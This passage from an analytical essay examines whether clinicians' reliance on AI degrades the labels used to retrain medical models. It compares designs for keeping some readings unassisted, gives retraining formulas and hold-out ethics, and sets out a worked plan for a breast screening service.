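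Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that models' scores rose after the correction, while their rankings stayed broadly similar. The old version had apparently marked some correct answers as wrong, much as the deskilled labeler's marks made a better model's real findings look like false alarms.

Neither audit provides evidence that the experts had lost skill. Nobody measured their unaided performance before and after they used AI, and experts can approve a faulty test for simpler reasons: the task is difficult, time is short or the original material served another purpose. Programmers wrote the SWE-bench tests to check one particular fix, and OpenAI's reviewers then had to imagine every other fix that might also be correct. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so few people can check one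 thoroughly.

The audits also suggest that stronger models can expose errors as well as hide them. A weak model fails many tasks that have nothing wrong with them, so its failures are little help in finding faulty ones. When a model that solves most tasks keeps failing one, the test is more likely to be at fault. An AI reviewer can also check hundreds of difficult problems without getting tired. But a model is less likely to expose errors that the experts and the model both make.

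To find out whether deskilling contributed to the errors in a set of labels, a developer could take random samples of labels from before and after professionals began using AI. The same reviewers would check both samples without knowing which was which, preferably against pathology or another independent source. If errors were equally common in both, deskilling would be an unlikely explanation. If errors had increased, mainly in cases that the AI also got wrong, deskilling would be much more plausible, although automation bias could produce the same pattern. Testing the labelers with the AI hidden would help distinguish the two.

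## Keeping some practitioners or cases free of AI

To find out whether deskilling has made labels worse, a developer needs to compare them with something AI has not influenced. This comparison gets harder as more hospitals adopt AI. Several professional bodies and research groups have proposed that doctors continue to do some work without AI, mostly to preserve their skills. Only some of these proposals would also give developers something to compare labels with.

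### What the proposals ask for

Health Education England's *The risk of deskilling*, guidance for NHS staff last reviewed in April 2023, suggests that it may be appropriate for people to handle some cases manually. This would help them retain their skills and let the hospital monitor the AI against human performance on current data. The guidance doesn't specify what proportion of cases to handle this way or how to choose them.

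Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) base a similar proposal on aviation in *Flight rules for clinical AI*. Most of them are eye doctors, and some work in Lufthansa's flight safety department. Airlines encourage pilots to fly manually on some routine flights, and the European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Ong and colleagues suggest "manual proficiency quotas", under which clinicians would handle some cases without AI. Their results on those cases would serve as a baseline for detecting drift in both the clinician and the AI. The paper also suggests "surprise breaks" from AI to test whether staff can work safely without it.

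Pilots practise manual flying when, for example, the workload is low or the weather is good. A doctor who likewise worked without AI only on easier cases would stay in practice, but nobody could fairly compare her results with the AI's results on all patients.

Other proposals aim only to maintain skill. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), the European transplant society's position paper, briefly recommends periodic "AI-off" practice to preserve independent reasoning. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that trainees assess selected cases themselves, then explain what the AI added and where it might be wrong. Cancer-care staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* wanted a plan requiring clinicians to do a certain amount of work without AI, such as outlining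 structures on scans by hand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI agents regularly do exercises unaided and rotate between doing a task with and without assistance.

Unaided work can serve as a comparison if the cases are chosen at random, the professionals' answers are saved before the AI's output appears, and the correct answers come from a separate source. The NHS guidance and Ong and colleagues intend a comparison but leave out most of these details. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* goes further by proposing periodic "AI-off anchors", in which clinicians work without AI on cases comparable to their assisted ones. It warns that clinicians probably get more AI support on harder cases, so a link between heavy support and poor later performance doesn't prove that the support caused it.

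Even these proposals would create only comparison cases read without AI. The practitioners reading those cases would use AI the rest of the time, so they could not serve as a reference group that had never used it.

No hospital or screening service is known to keep a group of practitioners who work without AI. The closest arrangement was the Polish trial, summarised by the American College of Gastroenterology (2025), that switched the AI on or off by date, but the same doctors worked both with and without it. The UK's diabetic eye screening programme regularly tests its human graders, which Ong and colleagues call one of the few examples of such benchmarking in medicine. A programme that already tests its graders could add an unassisted group more easily than most.

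### Four ways to keep something unassisted

| Design | What it can measure | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent unassisted group | Whether AI users' skill and errors diverge from those of people who don't use AI | Extra or slower readings, and a separate training route | Members differ from other practitioners, leave, or learn the AI's habits from colleagues |
| Rotation between assisted and unassisted periods | How the same people perform with and without AI | Slower work in unassisted periods | Effects of AI use carry over into the unassisted periods |
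| Random share of cases read unaided | How current staff and the current AI perform on current patients | An unaided reading of each chosen case | All the readers have used AI, so errors they learned from it remain |
| Archive of labels from before AI | How today's readers compare with earlier ones on the same cases | Storage, and checking the labels | It goes out of date and can't be created later |

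Rotation lets each doctor serve as her own comparison, but that comparison can mislead. In the Polish study, after the AI was introduced, the adenoma detection rate with it was about three percentage points higher than the rate without it, but about three points lower than the rate before doctors had it.

Differences between the patients may explain some of this. But if using the AI had weakened the doctors' unaided search, comparing colonoscopies done with and without it in the same months would make the AI look better than it was. In Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, Yuichi Mori, one of the study's authors, raises this possibility about earlier trials.

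A break between the two periods might help. In the European endoscopy society's position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues say a washout period might be needed to observe AI's influence on endoscopists neutrally. They recommend tracking measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after a system is introduced, and considering removing it if there are unwanted effects. They don't say how long the washout should last, and the right length seems to be unknown.

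A health service could withhold AI from a random share of cases, which gives the best picture of current patients, or from whole hospitals chosen by lot. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare these options for a *hold-out set*, a group of patients whose doctors don't see a model's risk score. They prefer choosing individual patients at random, because a few hospitals may not represent the whole population. But whole hospitals have an advantage for studying deskilling, because doctors in a hospital without AI can't pick up the AI's habits from colleagues who work with them.

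The archive is the cheapest design, and the only one that records how people judged cases before they had used the AI. A hospital about to introduce AI can save these readings at little cost, but one that introduced it years ago may have to rely on whatever its old systems kept.

### Who belongs in the group

Doctors who volunteer to work without AI may be unusually confident in their own skill. This helps if they supply labels, since a developer wants the best unaided readers. But it distorts measurements of deskilling, because any gap between them and AI users could have existed before the others began using AI.

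The service can recruit more volunteers than it needs and draw lots to decide who works without AI. The rest use AI and serve as the comparison group. Because both groups volunteered, volunteering can't explain a difference between them, but the result may not apply to doctors who would never have volunteered.

Past exposure to AI is harder to deal with. A doctor who stops using AI may keep repeating errors she learned from it, so a group of former users can't be treated as unassisted. Ideally, members would join before they have ever used AI for the task.

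If 8% of the members of an AI-free group leave each year, 43% of the original members remain after ten years. If all the replacements trained with AI, the group would gradually come to resemble the AI users, and comparing the two might not reveal a real loss of skill in the profession. The remaining original members would also be ten years older, and age or unfamiliarity with new equipment could lower their scores.

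A permanent group working without AI needs recruits who learned the task unaided. Ong and colleagues worry about "never skilling", where trainees who always have AI don't acquire the skill. They suggest that trainees should perhaps not have access to AI until they reach basic competence. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* raises the same concern about sonographers, but notes that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that profession.

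The endoscopy society agrees in its statement that clinicians need basic competence before they use AI, but it makes no recommendation on when trainees should start because the evidence is too limited. A health service could gather evidence by randomly assigning trainees to start using AI early or late. The late starters could label cases without AI in the meantime.

### How much a small group can help

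The earlier retraining calculation can include an unassisted group. Suppose it supplies a share q of the labels in each round and finds a share u of all lesions. As before, s is the model's sensitivity, h is the share of its misses that assisted labelers add, and c is the share of labelled lesions that the next model learns to find:

s′ = c{(1 − q)[s + h(1 − s)] + qu}

Repeated retraining settles where s′ equals s:

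s* = c[(1 − q)h + qu] ÷ [1 − c(1 − q)(1 − h)]

The table uses the most pessimistic case from before, in which assisted labelers add only 5% of the model's misses and c is 95%.

| Share of labels from the unassisted group (q) | Eventual sensitivity if the group finds 90% of lesions | Eventual sensitivity if it finds 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| 5% | 62% | 55% |
| 10% | 68% | 58% |
| 20% | 75% | 62% |
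| 50% | 82% | 65% |

Having 10% of the labels made without AI raises sensitivity by about 20 points, and increasing that share to 20% adds only 7 more. A small share has such a large effect because unaided labelers mark lesions that the assisted labelers have stopped noticing. The next model finds some of these lesions, and the assisted labelers then keep them in their labels.

These figures depend on the same assumptions as the earlier ones, and on the group's own skill not declining. If the group can't label enough cases, a developer can give the group's labels extra weight in training, but the model will then depend heavily on a few examples.

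The formula leaves out any harm to patients who go without AI. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, include it in their calculation for a different problem. Their example is a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors can give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases, so a model retrained on those women would underestimate the risk. To avoid this, the developer retrains only on women whose doctors never saw a score. The expected number of cases is:

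total cases = n × k₁ + (N − n) × k₂(n)

Here N is the number of pregnancies and n is the number held out. The risk per pregnancy is k₁ without a score and k₂(n) with a score trained on n women. Holding out more women improves the score but leaves fewer to benefit from it.

For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, two methods gave best hold-out sizes of 10,271 (2.6%) and 13,313. Both sizes imply almost the same total number of cases, 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a larger hold-out set when in doubt, because one that is too small can do more damage than one that is too large. They had no access to the original patient data and used synthetic records to estimate how the score improves with more training data.

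The 2.6% figure doesn't apply to image labels, because the aim was to observe outcomes that the score had not influenced. The method is still useful for a developer who must withhold AI.

### Withholding a tool that may help

Holding out patients puts them at higher risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give two values for the risk of pre-eclampsia without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%, which imply roughly 17 or 32 extra cases among the women held out. They argue that not using a hold-out set is often unethical, because a hold-out set limits the harm to a small group, while a badly updated score can harm everyone.

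Chislett and colleagues broadly agree but take the conflict with individual patients' interests more seriously. A doctor is supposed to act in her patient's interest, which normally means using an accurate score if one exists. Selecting patients at random without their consent limits their autonomy, but asking for volunteers produces an unrepresentative set. Consent also doesn't justify exposing volunteers to serious harm.

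The same conflict could arise in breast screening. At the detection rates in the MASAI trial, screening 10,000 women without AI would miss about 14 more cancers than screening them with it.

For scans, though, the hospital can usually delay the AI's output, rather than withhold it, until the radiologist has locked her own answer. The patient benefits from both readings, and the developer gets an unaided label. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a similar arrangement outside medicine, where twelve experts scored teaching videos before seeing an AI judge's ratings. The researcher who set the reference standard had seen the AI's comments, so the study also compared the scores with a consensus based only on the blind ratings.

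A delayed AI reading may also be nearly as good for retraining as a separate group of labelers. Suppose unaided readers catch 60% of the model's misses, and the final label also includes everything the AI found. If the rest of the labels come from the same assisted labelers as before, sensitivity settles at 67% when 10% of labels come from this process and at 75% when 20% do. A separate group that finds 90% of lesions gives almost the same results.

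But a reader who sees the AI's output after every case may gradually start making the same errors. To keep her from seeing it, someone else has to compare her answer with the AI's and decide what to do about the patient.

Delay is impossible or impractical for some tasks:

- In a colonoscopy, the doctor searches and removes polyps during the same procedure. She could examine each stretch of bowel twice, first without AI and then with it, but this would take longer and might be uncomfortable for the patient.
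- In an emergency such as a suspected stroke, even a few minutes may matter.
- Some systems act continuously, such as those that adjust anaesthetic doses during surgery, so there is no single answer to lock.
- Unaided work can take too long. In *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, a clinical scientist estimates that outlining organs by hand takes 30 to 120 minutes per patient, while the AI takes five or ten. A department with 1,000 patients a year would need 50 to 200 hours of specialist time to do a tenth of them by hand.

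For these tasks, archived or simulated cases are safer. Examining some patients without AI is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the AI helps. Randomised trials had found that AI improved the detection of growths during colonoscopy, but Mori and colleagues cite an analysis of non-randomised studies that found no improvement in everyday practice. Until this disagreement is resolved, a hospital could reasonably run a trial in which some patients are examined without AI, with their consent.

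### When the AI is better than the group

If the AI eventually finds far more lesions than any unaided person, labels from the unassisted group could lower its sensitivity. Under the formula, this happens in some cases. For example, if the assisted labelers still catch 60% of the model's misses, sensitivity settles at 92% without the group, but at 90% if a fifth of the labels come from people who find 90% of lesions unaided. The group's labels improve the model only if cu, the share of lesions its members find unaided, is higher than the sensitivity the model would reach without them.

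A poor reference standard can also distort estimates of how much AI helps. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 51 participants judged 50 medical images with and without AI. Their unaided accuracy was about 60% against the original labels but about 79% against an independent radiologist standard. The benefit of AI also appeared smaller and less consistent against the radiologist standard. That analysis left out some of the images, so the better labels may not explain the whole difference.

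The unassisted group is most useful for finding lesions that the AI and its users overlook. Working without AI doesn't guarantee that the group's answers are correct, but a biopsy or follow-up can confirm the lesions it finds. Suppose there are 1,000 lesions, of which the AI finds 900 and the group finds 700. If the AI missed 30 of the lesions the group found, the group has exposed 30 of the AI's errors, despite finding 200 fewer lesions overall.

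The service could stop keeping a group of readers free of AI if that group catches no more of the AI's misses than assisted readers do, on a test large enough to detect a difference. It could then spend the time on better follow-up.

Some skills may not be worth preserving. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* considers the loss of some skills inevitable and prioritizes those critical for patient safety and for working in places with different amounts of AI. For labeling, the skills to protect are those that no outcome or mechanical check can replace.

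### Who would pay

An employer that has some work done without AI pays for the extra time it takes, while much of the benefit goes to others. One hospital's labels will probably make little difference to a model trained on data from many hospitals, and any improvement helps competitors as much as the hospital that paid. Even a hospital that considers unassisted work valuable may therefore wait for others to do it.

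Aviation deals with this partly through regulation. When all airlines in a jurisdiction have to provide simulator training, none loses out to a competitor by doing so. Ong and colleagues note that aviation has well-resourced central bodies to support safety, while healthcare's equivalents may be more fragmented or less well funded.

A national screening programme is probably the most natural funder, because it runs many services and bears the cost of missed cancers. Regulators could require evidence from an unassisted group before approving a retrained model. Developers could contribute, but a company shouldn't choose or directly pay the people whose labels decide whether its product passes. There is some precedent for sharing the cost of medical data, since the European transplant society has created a registry platform for transplant recipients and living donors with support from the European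 Commission, according to Kourounis and colleagues.

### A plan for one screening service

Suppose a breast screening service examines 50,000 women a year and is about to introduce AI. Two radiologists currently read each scan, for a total of 100,000 readings a year. If AI cuts the workload by 44%, as in the MASAI trial, 56,000 readings remain. The other numbers in this plan are invented or based on that trial's results.

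1. Before the launch, the service archives three years of unaided readings. They include about 1,200 women with cancer, and the new model misses the cancer in 300 of them. Radiologists who know where each cancer was exclude those that aren't visible on the scan, which leaves 180.
2. The service asks its twelve radiologists who would be willing to work without AI, and draws four of the volunteers by lot. All twelve take an unaided test of 800 scans, including the 180 that the model got wrong. They repeat it every two years, with some new cases so that they can't rely on memory.
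3. Each year, software chooses 10,000 scans at random. One of the four unassisted radiologists reads each scan and locks her answer. The usual AI-assisted reading also takes place, with neither reader seeing the other's answer, and another radiologist settles any disagreement. Every woman still gets the benefit of AI.
4. The service follows all the women until their next screening to find cancers that everyone missed.
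5. One of the four, chosen by lot, joins the AI users each year, and a radiologist who has never used AI for screening takes her place. Her unaided scores before and after the move help separate the effect of AI from differences between people.

The random sample might produce these results in a typical year:

| Among the 10,000 women | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Found at screening or before the next one | 80 |
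| Found by the AI | 60 |
| Missed by the AI | 20 |
| Missed by the AI but visible on the scan | 12 |
| Of those 12, found by AI-assisted radiologists | 4 |
| Of those 12, found by unassisted radiologists | 7 |

The unassisted readings would reveal between three and seven cancers that the usual process had missed, depending on how many cancers both groups find. This assumes that the radiologist who settles disagreements recognises the missed cancers. The extra readings would also raise some false alarms.

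One year's results are too few to show that the two groups differ, since the difference between 7 and 4 out of 12 could easily be chance. The test with 180 of the model's misses measures skill much better. The random sample provides labels for current patients and can correct the model's test score.

The service should decide in advance how to respond to the test results. If the share of the model's misses that AI users find falls from 60% to 45% while the unassisted group stays at 60%, deskilling is a likely explanation. The service should then retrain the AI users and stop supplying their labels for model training unless someone has checked them. If both groups decline, a shared cause, such as harder test cases, is more likely.

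Twelve radiologists are too few for a precise comparison, however many scans they read. If changes in skill typically vary by 10 percentage points from one radiologist to another, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 12 points. If ten services ran the same plan and combined their results, the margin would be about 4 points.

| Work | Readings per year |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted screening | 56,000 |
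| Unaided readings of the random sample | 10,000 |
| Unaided test, averaged over two years | 4,800 |
| Total | 70,800 |

The extra 14,800 readings offset about a third of the work that AI saved. At one minute each, they take 247 hours a year, or 18 seconds per woman screened. Preparing the test, settling disagreements and following up patients would take more time.

A service that can't carry out the whole plan should start with the archive and the first unaided test. It can add the random sample later, but once its radiologists have used AI for a year, the service can no longer measure how well they read scans before they started using it.
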